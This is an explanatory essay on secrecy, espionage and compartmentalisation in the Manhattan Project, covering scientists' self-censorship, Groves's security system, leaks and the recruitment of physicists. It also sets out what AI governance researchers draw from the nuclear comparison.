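# The Manhattan Project as a Precedent for Secret AI Research: Scientists, Spies and the Limits of Secrecy

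## What was the Manhattan Project, and why do people compare AI research to it?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. The US Army took charge of the work in the summer of 1942. Three years later, American aircraft dropped two of the bombs on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The project got its name because the Army's engineers name their districts after places, and this district had its first headquarters in Manhattan. General Leslie Groves, the engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, ran the project from September 1942, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the weapons.

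Almost all of this happened in secret. Gosling (2010) writes in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, that many workers learned what they had been making only from radio reports about Hiroshima. But by then, Soviet intelligence had collected thousands of pages of the project's technical papers. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest in both the secrecy and the spying, partly because some people now propose a Manhattan Project for AI.

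### From fission to Hiroshima

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons (uncharged particles found in atomic nuclei) and split its nuclei into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled the Nazis, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out how much energy this released. Frisch called it fission. Each split also releases a few new neutrons, which can split more nuclei and release more neutrons in a chain reaction. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts three physicists (Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer) who independently saw this possibility after the news of fission spread, all within about a week. A fourth, Leo Szilard, had thought of a chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it.

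The American government was slow to act. A letter from Albert Einstein reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, and Roosevelt set up a committee whose first outlay was $6,000. In July 1941 a British group, the MAUD Committee, argued that ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would make a bomb small enough for an existing aircraft to carry. After that the Americans moved fast. Ord estimates that they spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after Groves's appointment as in the three years before it. The dates below come from Gosling, the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* and the American Institute of Physics's *Nuclear energy chronology*.

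| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in Berlin |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt sets up a committee on uranium |
| July 1941 | Britain's MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible |
| August–September 1942 | The Army creates the Manhattan Engineer District; Groves takes command |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's group in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
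| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production plants |
| 1943 | British scientists join the American project |
| 1944 | Oak Ridge starts producing uranium-235; large reactors go up at Hanford |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 August 1945 | A uranium bomb destroys Hiroshima |
| 9 August 1945 | A plutonium bomb destroys Nagasaki |
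| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |

### Two routes to a bomb

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, a substance that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The project had two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and pursued both at once.

Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not work as the explosive in a bomb. The two are isotopes, versions of one element that differ slightly in weight but behave identically in chemical reactions, so they cannot be separated chemically. Separating them takes enormous plants that use the difference in weight to increase the share of uranium-235 a little at a time. The bomb itself was comparatively easy to design. A gun inside the casing fired one piece of uranium into another.

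Plutonium was easier to produce than bomb-grade uranium but harder to use in a bomb. A reactor (then called a "pile") turns common uranium-238 into plutonium, which can be extracted chemically because it is a different element. Ord estimates that the uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route, and it yielded fewer bombs. But reactor-made plutonium contains some plutonium-240, an isotope that makes the chain reaction start too early, so the two pieces in a gun would melt before they met. According to the US Department of Energy's online history of the project, measurements at Oak Ridge confirmed the problem in the summer of 1944. The project gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July.

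That left implosion, in which surrounding explosives compress a plutonium core. The compression has to be even from every side, and Seth Neddermeyer, who ran the early tests with little support, had struggled to achieve this. Oppenheimer had already put more effort into implosion after the mathematician John von Neumann visited in late 1943, and now he reorganised the whole laboratory around it. Success still looked unlikely. Ord doubts that the implosion bomb would have arrived in time without von Neumann and two other specialists, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He also suspects that the physicists might have abandoned plutonium if they had foreseen the plutonium-240 problem earlier.

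### Sites and scale

The early research took place on university campuses. At Columbia, in New York, Fermi and Szilard experimented with uranium and graphite, while John Dunning's group worked on gaseous diffusion. This method passes uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter isotope gets through slightly more easily. At Berkeley, in California, Ernest Lawrence adapted his particle accelerators to separate isotopes with magnets, and Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium in early 1941. Arthur Compton gathered the reactor work at the University of Chicago in 1942. His laboratory was called the Metallurgical Laboratory as cover for research on making plutonium, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

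Production needed more room than a university campus had. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, housed the plants that separated uranium-235, along with a small test reactor. Hanford, in Washington State, had the large reactors that made plutonium. Scientists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, which the National Park Service's *Places of the Manhattan Project* describes as a secret weapons laboratory on a mesa in New Mexico. In Canada, according to the Nuclear Museum, the project coordinated its work with the Montreal Laboratory and with Chalk River in Ontario, the site of one of the first heavy-water reactors. Heavy water, like graphite, slows neutrons so that they split more nuclei. The project also used many smaller sites. The Department of Energy's *Other Places* mentions scores of industrial contractors, including the chemical company Monsanto, which rented properties in Dayton, Ohio, to produce polonium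 for the bombs' initiators.

Ord puts the Manhattan Project's cost up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about $30 billion in 2016 money, or nine days of American war spending. Of this, 60% went to Oak Ridge, 20% to Hanford and 4% to Los Alamos. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, made up about 8% of the total.

Most accounts give the number of people employed by contractors at the peak in June 1944, which was a little over 125,000. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, thinks this figure is misleading because people kept leaving. Monthly turnover among Hanford's construction workers averaged 20%. Using a once-secret personnel report and assuming a replacement rate of about 17% a month, he estimates that roughly 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Ord's figure of about 500,000 for the whole project rests on this estimate.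 The Nuclear Museum's "more than 600,000" is close to the number of hires that Wellerstein reads off a chart running to the end of 1946. These larger totals count hires, so a worker who quit and came back may be counted twice.

The number of scientists is even less certain, because nobody took a careful census. Ord cites an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, with roughly a third to a half of them at Los Alamos. That is a little hard to reconcile with Wellerstein's employment chart, which never shows more than a couple of thousand people at Los Alamos and its associated sites. But the chart counts only contractor employees at any one time, so soldiers and turnover may explain the difference.

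Physicists were much harder to find than builders, which the budget doesn't show. Ord sorts the steps towards the bomb into "grind", where money and labour bring steady progress, and "insight", where a few very able people bring sudden progress. Separating uranium was mostly grind, but implosion needed a good deal of insight, and extra money could not have produced many more elite scientists before the war ended.

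### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and a program that combines them with whatever a user types in to calculate a reply. Developers start with random weights and collect an enormous amount of data, much of it text. During training, software repeatedly runs the model to predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Further training on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers makes the model more useful. All of this requires compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which developers install by the thousand in data centres. It also requires algorithms, meaning the design of the model and the procedure for training it. An algorithmic insight, a better idea about either, can often be explained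 in a few sentences.

Ord's categories apply fairly well to AI research. Buying and running more chips is grind, and a new training method is insight. The finished weights are harder to classify because they are a product of both and are also a computer file. Anyone who copies the file and has suitable hardware and software can run the model, whereas a thief who copied the drawings of the Nagasaki bomb would still have needed the plutonium.

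### Two kinds of secrecy

Secrecy of existence means keeping outsiders from knowing that a programme exists or what it is for. Secrecy of content means keeping its technical results from them. A government can lose one and keep the other, and in the Manhattan Project, measures that protected technical results sometimes revealed that the project existed or what it was for.

In 1940 Vannevar Bush, who headed the government's new defence research committee, blocked further publication on uranium, and other physicists held back their own papers at Szilard's urging. Soviet scientists then noticed that the names of prominent American physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. Ord is unsure whether the Americans could realistically have avoided this.

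By August 1945 the project's existence was no longer secret, and Groves concentrated on protecting its technical details. He expected the scientists to scatter after the war and talk about their work, so he commissioned a public account, the Smyth Report, to establish what they could discuss and what they could be prosecuted for revealing. It came out on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. The first release contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can stall a reactor. The second release omitted it, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions sentence by sentence realized from the deletion that the problem was important.

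### What AI researchers take from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions to find lessons for AI. It groups them by the problem they address, and those on the early years of nuclear technology disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign to keep fission research out of print and found that it had at best limited or ambiguous success. Ord expects that key ideas would leak to rivals within about two months to two years even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos, and concludes that safety research cannot wait until the end. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy itself can harm deliberation inside organisations and the trust that cooperation needs.

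The other works mostly concern later periods. Some borrow from deterrence theory. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states don't seek AI dominance because their rivals could attack the infrastructure they would need to achieve it. Many discuss an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A newer group turns to the domestic regulation of nuclear power, which requires operators to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level.

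Critics of the comparison say the two technologies are too different. A nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, so controls that suit nuclear weapons could stifle AI. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments took control of nuclear work early. AI is also digital, which makes it hard to detect and inspect. Some authors answer this last point by treating advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, since chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who make that case in detail, concede that chips give off no radiation for an inspector to find and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

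Hatz accepts most of these differences, but replies that few authors who make the comparison want to copy a nuclear institution outright, as the critics assume. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, or use the postwar plans for international control of atomic energy to show that governments once took very ambitious ideas seriously. They also look for warnings, and the differences can be useful for that. For example, working out why nuclear inspection would fail for software teaches us something about software.

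This is partly persuasive, but her selection rules favour it. She left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and a critic who thinks the comparison worthless has little reason to write the kind of study she included. The reply also defends forecasts less well. Ord's estimate of how fast ideas would leak from an AI project depends on how closely today's engineers, and the spies who might approach them, resemble their wartime counterparts, and he offers it as a guess. Zaidi and Dafoe also worry that the atomic bomb is a single case. Ord is more hopeful, because all five major powers of the war attempted a bomb and their programmes can be compared, though only the American one had produced a weapon by August 1945.

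## How did the wartime project keep its secrets, and at what cost?

The Manhattan Project's secrecy started as an informal agreement among physicists. By the end of the war it governed the letters, telephone calls and conversations of a workforce larger than most companies'. It worked well against Germany and Japan but badly against the Soviet Union. Some of the project's scientists thought it slowed them down or put people in danger.

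### The physicists censor themselves

Leo Szilard wanted secrecy years before the discovery of fission. In 1935 he proposed that scientists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He also patented his idea for a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard got a cool reception. Leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, and some suspected he was after money.

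When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took his worry to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. He thought it was cautious to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought caution meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen.

The other group likely to settle whether fission releases neutrons was Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris. Szilard wrote to him on 2 February that he might later send a cable proposing that everyone withhold their results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning that he was working on fission but saying nothing about secrecy. The French therefore had a private letter from a man without a job and a sign that a famous rival was working on the same problem. No cable came, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature*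 that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent the papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for withholding them. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he heard of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases.

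On 31 March his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to the journals as usual, so that each discovery had a date, but that the journals delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. A surprising number of people agreed, including two prominent British physicists, a competing group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr also agreed, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

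Joliot-Curie refused. His team first replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news agency had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard explained that this work concerned a harmless side effect, but the team's final answer was to publish now. According to Weart, Joliot-Curie refused partly because he believed in open science and expected others to break the pact and take the credit, which would have cost him funding for nuclear power research. He also thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind anyone had yet imagined, a mass of natural uranium weighing tons.

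On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, one week after the paper appeared.

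Weart thinks Szilard nearly succeeded. That is probably generous, since several people had thought of the chain reaction independently and newspapers were already writing about it. But a few months' silence in 1939 might have delayed the German programme, and the letters to Berlin suggest that the French paper helped start it.

### Graphite and plutonium

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the new government committee on uranium to organise some censorship, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. The committee did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral sitting in on a meeting told the physicists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

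Szilard had already withheld a long paper of his own on reactors. He then asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement that Fermi and Herbert Anderson had made, which showed that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons. This meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper at the request, but he complied after George Pegram, the senior physicist who had given up on secrecy the year before, changed his mind and took Szilard's side.

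Later in 1940 German physicists measured carbon's absorption wrongly. They gave up on graphite and chose heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's number could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published good results on graphite in the *Physical Review* that same year, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. Fermi's name might have drawn more attention, though.

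The plutonium story is similar. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also undergo fission. He had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication, but on 15 June the Berkeley scientists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who hadn't seen the connection with fission, announced in print that they had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Ord reports that German scientists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb on their own in July 1940. The Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies. Holding back Turner's paper therefore gained very little against Germany but possibly a good deal against the Soviet Union, which Szilard was not especially worried about.

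The Berkeley paper angered physicists as far away as Britain, and the protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to set up a proper system. He used his place on a National Research Council committee to write to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission. A group of physicists would read the papers by post and hold back the sensitive ones, with a promise to print them later under their original dates. Within a few weeks this covered all American research on fission. A similar plan had failed in 1939, but now France was falling. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

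### How Groves's system worked

Breit's committee could stop a paper but could not control what people said or whom they worked with. In March 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the larger project and demanded "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the fact that there was a secret. Michael Falcone's review in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) notes that the American state had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s and made one up as it went along.

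The central rule was compartmentalisation, which meant giving workers only the information they needed for their own tasks. Vannevar Bush's defence research committee had required it since 1940, and General Groves enforced it much more widely. In a memoir extract on the Isegoria blog, *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025), Groves says that people were to understand their part in the effort and nothing more. According to the Nuclear Museum, the security staff worried that an enemy network might piece the project together from stray phrases and place names. Compartmentalisation limited how much any one person could let slip.

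Around this rule Groves and his staff built several others:

- **Pledges and clearances.** Every worker signed a promise of silence, and investigators looked into people's pasts before clearing them for secret work.
- **Paper.** Groves preferred to give orders aloud. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 6* he explains that anything on paper became a security hazard.
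- **Code words.** Scientists called the bomb "the gadget" and plutonium "49", from the last digits of its atomic number, 94, and its mass number, 239. The plants at Oak Ridge had names like K-25 and Y-12. Niels Bohr, who came to America after escaping from occupied Denmark, became "Nicholas Baker".
- **Letters and telephones.** Los Alamos residents handed in their letters unsealed, and censors also read what arrived. The Nuclear Museum lists what residents could not mention: where in New Mexico they lived, their colleagues' names and professions, their work, and how many people were there. Security staff listened to telephone calls too.

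Agents also followed people. Wellerstein found an agents' memo describing Bohr and his son wandering through traffic, deep in thought, until an agent saved them from a car. The project had rules about travel and cover stories as well.

Clearances were less rigid than the rest of the system because physicists were scarce. Early in 1942 the Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy, arguing that a doubtful scientist was safer under oath and under observation than left outside to speculate. He could even imagine taking in practically every American physicist who knew the subject. Groves made a similar choice about Oppenheimer. By his account, quoted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind, and he*, the security organisation was unwilling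 to clear Oppenheimer because of his past associations, but Groves read the evidence himself and appointed him.

The government had no such hold over the press. Its Office of Censorship ran a voluntary scheme with no fines, mainly by sending editors lists of topics to avoid. On 28 June 1943 its director, Byron Price, asked them not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing, atomic fission or anything equivalent. Every editor in the country could infer from such a request that the subject was important. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran the Hanford site, agreed with the local papers that they would write nothing and he would make sure they had the story when it broke. He kept his promise on the day of the Hiroshima bombing.

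According to Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source of* (2025), Groves wanted nothing published that might draw attention to any part of the project, even if it didn't mention the bomb. In 1945 two intelligence officers called in Abe Krash, the editor of the University of Chicago's student newspaper, because it had printed a harmless profile of Compton. Krash later found this preposterous, because anyone who had lunch in the university's dining hall could see Fermi and Szilard there, and they were obviously in Chicago for scientific work.

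### The compromise at Los Alamos

Compartmentalisation suits work that a manager can divide into known tasks. An operator who keeps a dial's needle between two marks doesn't need to know what the machine is for. But the scientists designing the bomb didn't yet know which facts would matter, and they were used to discussing their problems with anyone who might help.

In his memo of 21 June 1943, "Dissemination of Information", Oppenheimer tried to settle how freely scientists at Los Alamos could share information. Wellerstein describes the memo as a middle ground between the complete exchange that most of the scientists preferred and Groves's strict need-to-know. Oppenheimer also held regular colloquia, where the leaders of the research divisions shared their problems and results. In *Loose Talk*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, Shapin (2021) says that Oppenheimer won the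 argument by telling Groves that technical progress depended on letting scientists talk across specialities.

"Won" may be a little strong, because the memo still set limits, but it did move the main barrier to the edge of the site. Los Alamos was remote, fenced and guarded, so Groves could allow more talk inside than he would have on a university campus, where he thought secrets leaked too easily. This openness probably helped a great deal in 1944, when the laboratory had to reorganise around implosion. It also meant that a spy who got inside could learn about much more than his own job, as Klaus Fuchs did.

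### Secret from whom?

According to Shapin's summary of Wellerstein's history, the project's leaders hid the bomb from the Axis powers, from America's Soviet ally, and from the American public and Congress. Arguably, they hid it from Britain too. Groves said he wanted "to keep as much knowledge as possible from all other nations", and Wellerstein thinks this included Britain, even though British scientists were working for Groves.

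The secrecy worked against the Axis. After Germany's defeat, the British held its leading nuclear physicists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The physicists seemed surprised by the news of Hiroshima, and some suspected propaganda. In his replies to readers on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein treats this as good evidence that the secrecy worked, though he sees hints that the Germans and Japanese had suspicions. The most valuable secret kept from them may have been that a bomb was feasible. Ord compares the decision to build one to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. A government has good reason to stay out if it doubts that any amount of money will be enough, but it can spend with confidence once it knows the bomb will work.

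But the Americans were also lucky. On 13 March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran an article headlined "Forbidden City" by John Raper, a columnist who had been on holiday in New Mexico. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) reprints it in full. Raper named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, and described the fence, the armed guards and the mounted patrols. He wrote that a professor called J. Robert Oppenheimer, "the Second Einstein", was in charge, and that mechanics there apparently never finished a piece of work but passed it on to someone else. He also reported that some locals thought Oppenheimer was developing poison gas, while others talked of huge explosions. His favourite local theory was a beam that would stop the engines of German planes.

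Raper never mentioned an atomic bomb, but a spy who read that a theoretical physicist was running a hidden town full of explosions would have had a lead. Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, the military head of Los Alamos, told Groves that the security staff could not have prevented the leak. Thousands of local builders had worked on the site, residents shopped in Santa Fe, and Raper could have found the rest in *Who's Who*. Groves blocked any follow-up, including one planned by *Time*, and had Raper investigated. He considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

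There is no evidence that the Axis acted on the article. But outsiders who thought about it could work out what was happening. Early in 1945, seven Indian scientists on a cultural visit asked for a tour of the uranium plant in Tennessee. Alarmed security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had deduced the plant's purpose, as any technical person might.

The project failed badly against the Soviet Union, as the next sections show in detail. Its own statistics give little sign of this. They come from the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, a 36-volume record that Groves commissioned in late 1944. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* quotes the volume on security, which the government declassified only in 2014:

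| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Classified information reaching unauthorised people | over 1,500 |
| General investigations of subversion | more than 1,000 |
| Suspected sabotage | about 200 |
| Suspected espionage | about 100 |

The official text describes the hundred espionage cases as "suspected" and does not support the word "confirmed", which The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) used. Most of the 1,500 leaks were careless talk, and some were false alarms. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy of uranium-235, which they compared unfavourably with the power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

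If roughly 485,000 people passed through the project, 1,500 cases works out at about one for every 320 people. The rate mostly reflects how hard officers looked for loose talk. A good spy didn't talk carelessly, and he had clearance to see the papers he copied. The project's leaders did intend to keep the bomb from the Soviets, but they built most of their defences against careless leaks. Shapin writes that Groves worried more about such leaks than about Soviet agents, and the *Times* describes a huge blind spot towards the Soviet ally.

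Congress was easier to manage. Wellerstein points out that Germany probably couldn't have stopped the work by learning of it, whereas Congress could have cut the money or forced a public debate. As the bomb neared completion, Groves counted seven members of Congress who officially knew of it. Several others had noticed the large sums going to something called "Manhattan", including Senator Harry Truman, who tried to look into it. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel complained to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that he had heard about scientists "breaking down the atom" and a barrel of something that would keep Berlin burning for a year. He threatened to attack the budget in public. Stimson told him nothing, and Engel eventually gave way.

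Engel had roughly the right idea but kept quiet. By the summer of 1945, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Washington politicians and journalists treated the atomic weapon as an open secret. Ordinary workers knew far less. Wellerstein guesses that perhaps 1% of the project's employees knew before Hiroshima that they were building an atomic weapon. The leaders did prevent a debate in Congress, but partly by relying on wartime deference, which a government can't count on in peacetime.

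### Did it put workers in danger?

Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told the best-known story about the cost of this secrecy in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. The senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb would work, and the people under them didn't know what they were handling. When the physicist Emilio Segrè inspected the plant, he saw men wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. He asked whether they would treat the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

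The Army knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and reasoned that the Oak Ridge plant would never have that much purified material in one place. But a far smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. The radiation could kill everyone nearby, even though the material would not explode like a bomb. Physicists at Los Alamos calculated how much material the workers could safely collect, and Feynman travelled to Oak Ridge to explain the problem. He had to tell the engineers how neutrons behave, which was the kind of information the Army had been keeping from them. By his account, they then redesigned the plant.

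Feynman told this story thirty years later, and he loved stories in which he outwitted the Army. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog warns that his tales of cracked safes, holes in the fence and teased censors make the secrecy look sillier and more harmless than it was. The physics in this story is sound, though, and workers could hardly have avoided a danger that nobody had described to them. Segrè noticed the danger because he knew what each side knew, and the Army had wanted as few people as possible to know that much.

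The secrecy system also harmed people directly. Groves suspected Rossi Lomanitz, a student of Oppenheimer's, on grounds that Wellerstein considers fairly weak. Groves had Lomanitz's draft exemption removed and sent him to the war in the Pacific.

### Did it slow the work down?

Szilard, who had campaigned harder for secrecy than anyone, came to think that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb, and other scientists agreed. Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions of the project, joked that the rules barred him from talking to himself.

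Szilard's claim is hard to test because nobody built a second bomb under looser rules. He and his allies also pressed it hardest in late 1945, when they were arguing over how the government should control atomic research after the war. The clearest example of information failing to reach the people who needed it predates Groves. In 1941 the British sent the MAUD report to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American uranium committee. Ord recounts that Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They had spent two years thinking about a bomb that used slow neutrons, which would only have fizzled, and the British had already solved this problem. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. Secrecy made it easier for Briggs to make this mistake, though a better chairman would probably have shared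 the report.

Keeping a result from an enemy usually means keeping it from allies who could use it, and this happened with graphite too. Fermi's measurement went unpublished, and British physicists continued to think carbon was a poor choice of moderator until the Americans told them otherwise.

Groves disagreed with Szilard. In his memoir he claimed that compartmentalisation made the project more efficient, because people concentrated on their own jobs instead of satisfying their curiosity about everyone else's. According to the Nuclear Museum, his advice to the scientists was "Stick to your knitting!" Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, notes that most accounts portray Groves as a small-minded Army bureaucrat. The historian Stanley Goldberg disputes that portrait in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995). He argues that Groves understood how crucial the scientists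 were but saw their work as one of many critical parts of the project, alongside everything else needed to build the plants and make the material.

Both men have a point, and they were mostly talking about different people. Ord's distinction between grind and insight, described earlier, applies here. A pipefitter at Oak Ridge could probably work just as well without knowing about the bomb, provided that someone who did know had checked the plant for dangers, but a physicist working on implosion could not. Groves allowed the colloquia at Los Alamos, which suggests that he partly accepted this in practice. His strongest evidence is that the project went from his appointment to two working bombs in under three years. That shows that his system didn't prevent success, but not whether a more open project would have finished sooner.

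### Who got to decide?

Secrecy also limited who could argue about the bomb. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, Groves says he did not know whether Roosevelt ever asked about the project. Bush saw the president from time to time and sometimes spoke to Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins. As far as Groves knew, nothing else reached the White House. Roosevelt never told Truman, his vice-president in 1945, about the project. Truman learned the details only after Roosevelt died in April, less than four months before Hiroshima, and then had to make decisions about a weapon his advisers had been planning for years.

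Groves argued that telling more people would have led to more leaks and perhaps to the project's cancellation. He may have been right about the risk to the budget. But it is hard to find a good reason for keeping the secret from the vice-president, who had no vote on the budget and would take command of the weapon if the president died.

Some scientists disliked the secrecy more than the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard circulated a petition against using the bomb, and Teller declined to sign. He wrote to Szilard that it wasn't his place to object to how the military used the weapon, and that using it in combat might even be the best way to convince people that the next war would be fatal. He felt entitled to pursue only one cause, which was lifting the secrecy about the broad facts so that the public could judge them.

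Bohr went further, arguing in a memorandum of July 1944 that continued secrecy was a fallacy. He argued that other countries would eventually be able to build the bomb, and that if each worked in secret, each would have to prepare for the worst from the others. He concluded that only openness between states could prevent a nuclear arms race. He met both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, but persuaded neither. Oppenheimer and others at Los Alamos were more receptive. According to the CERN Courier, Szilard and James Franck in Chicago were also telling policymakers that the basic ideas could not stay secret and that many countries could make bombs if they had the material.

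They were right that the monopoly would be short. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the arms race followed. But Bohr's plan might not have prevented it. In her introduction to a roundtable, Eglė Rindzevičiūtė thinks it very unlikely that the Soviet Union would have supported international control in the 1940s, citing Stalin's paranoia and his government's own reasons for secrecy. Openness also has to be mutual, and Bohr had no obvious way to make a closed dictatorship reciprocate.

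Even so, Roosevelt and Churchill had less to lose by approaching Stalin than they believed. When Truman finally told him at Potsdam in July 1945 that America had a terrible new weapon, Stalin, who probably knew already, seemed oddly unimpressed.

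## How were scientists recruited and moved between sites without revealing the purpose?

Recruiting a physicist secretly was difficult because he had colleagues, students and usually a family who would want to know where he had gone. Recruiters couldn't tell these people, and often couldn't tell the physicist much either. They relied on persuasion, military orders and thin cover stories.

### Persuading a physicist

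Feynman learned the purpose of the work before he joined, although under compartmentalisation a recruit should have learned it afterwards, if at all. *Los Alamos From Below* describes how the physicist Robert Wilson came into his room at Princeton, where Feynman was a graduate student, and said he had funding for a secret job. Wilson wasn't supposed to discuss the job, but he told Feynman that he wanted to separate the isotopes of uranium for a bomb. He assumed that anyone who knew this would feel obliged to help. Feynman refused and promised to keep quiet. About three minutes after going back to his thesis, he started thinking about Hitler getting the bomb first, and by four o'clock he had a desk and was doing calculations for Wilson.

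This was an effective way to recruit a physicist, but it meant giving the secret to people who might say no. Others guessed the secret themselves. One recruit, then a science student, recalls in *Work on the Manhattan Project, Subsequent Events, and Little Known Facts* (2009) that when the Chicago laboratory interviewed him late in 1943, he suspected the job involved an atomic bomb, because popular magazines had hinted that one was possible. He went on to test ways of extracting plutonium from a reactor's uranium.

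Oppenheimer did some of the recruiting for Los Alamos himself. Feynman's wife had tuberculosis, and Oppenheimer worried whether there would be a hospital nearby for her. She ended up in Albuquerque, where she wrote to her husband that she could feel the censor looking over her shoulder. The censors told Feynman to make her stop mentioning them, because they feared that somebody might intercept a letter on its way from Albuquerque and learn that there was censorship.

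### Box 1663

The Princeton group was told not to buy train tickets to Albuquerque at the local station, which was so small that a run of them would look suspicious. Feynman reasoned that he could safely buy his there if everybody else bought theirs elsewhere. But the group had been sending crates of instruments to Albuquerque for weeks, and the man at the station told him, "Oh, so all this stuff is for you!" In Feynman's own account, the trick concerned where to buy the ticket, though some retellings have him zigzagging across the country by train.

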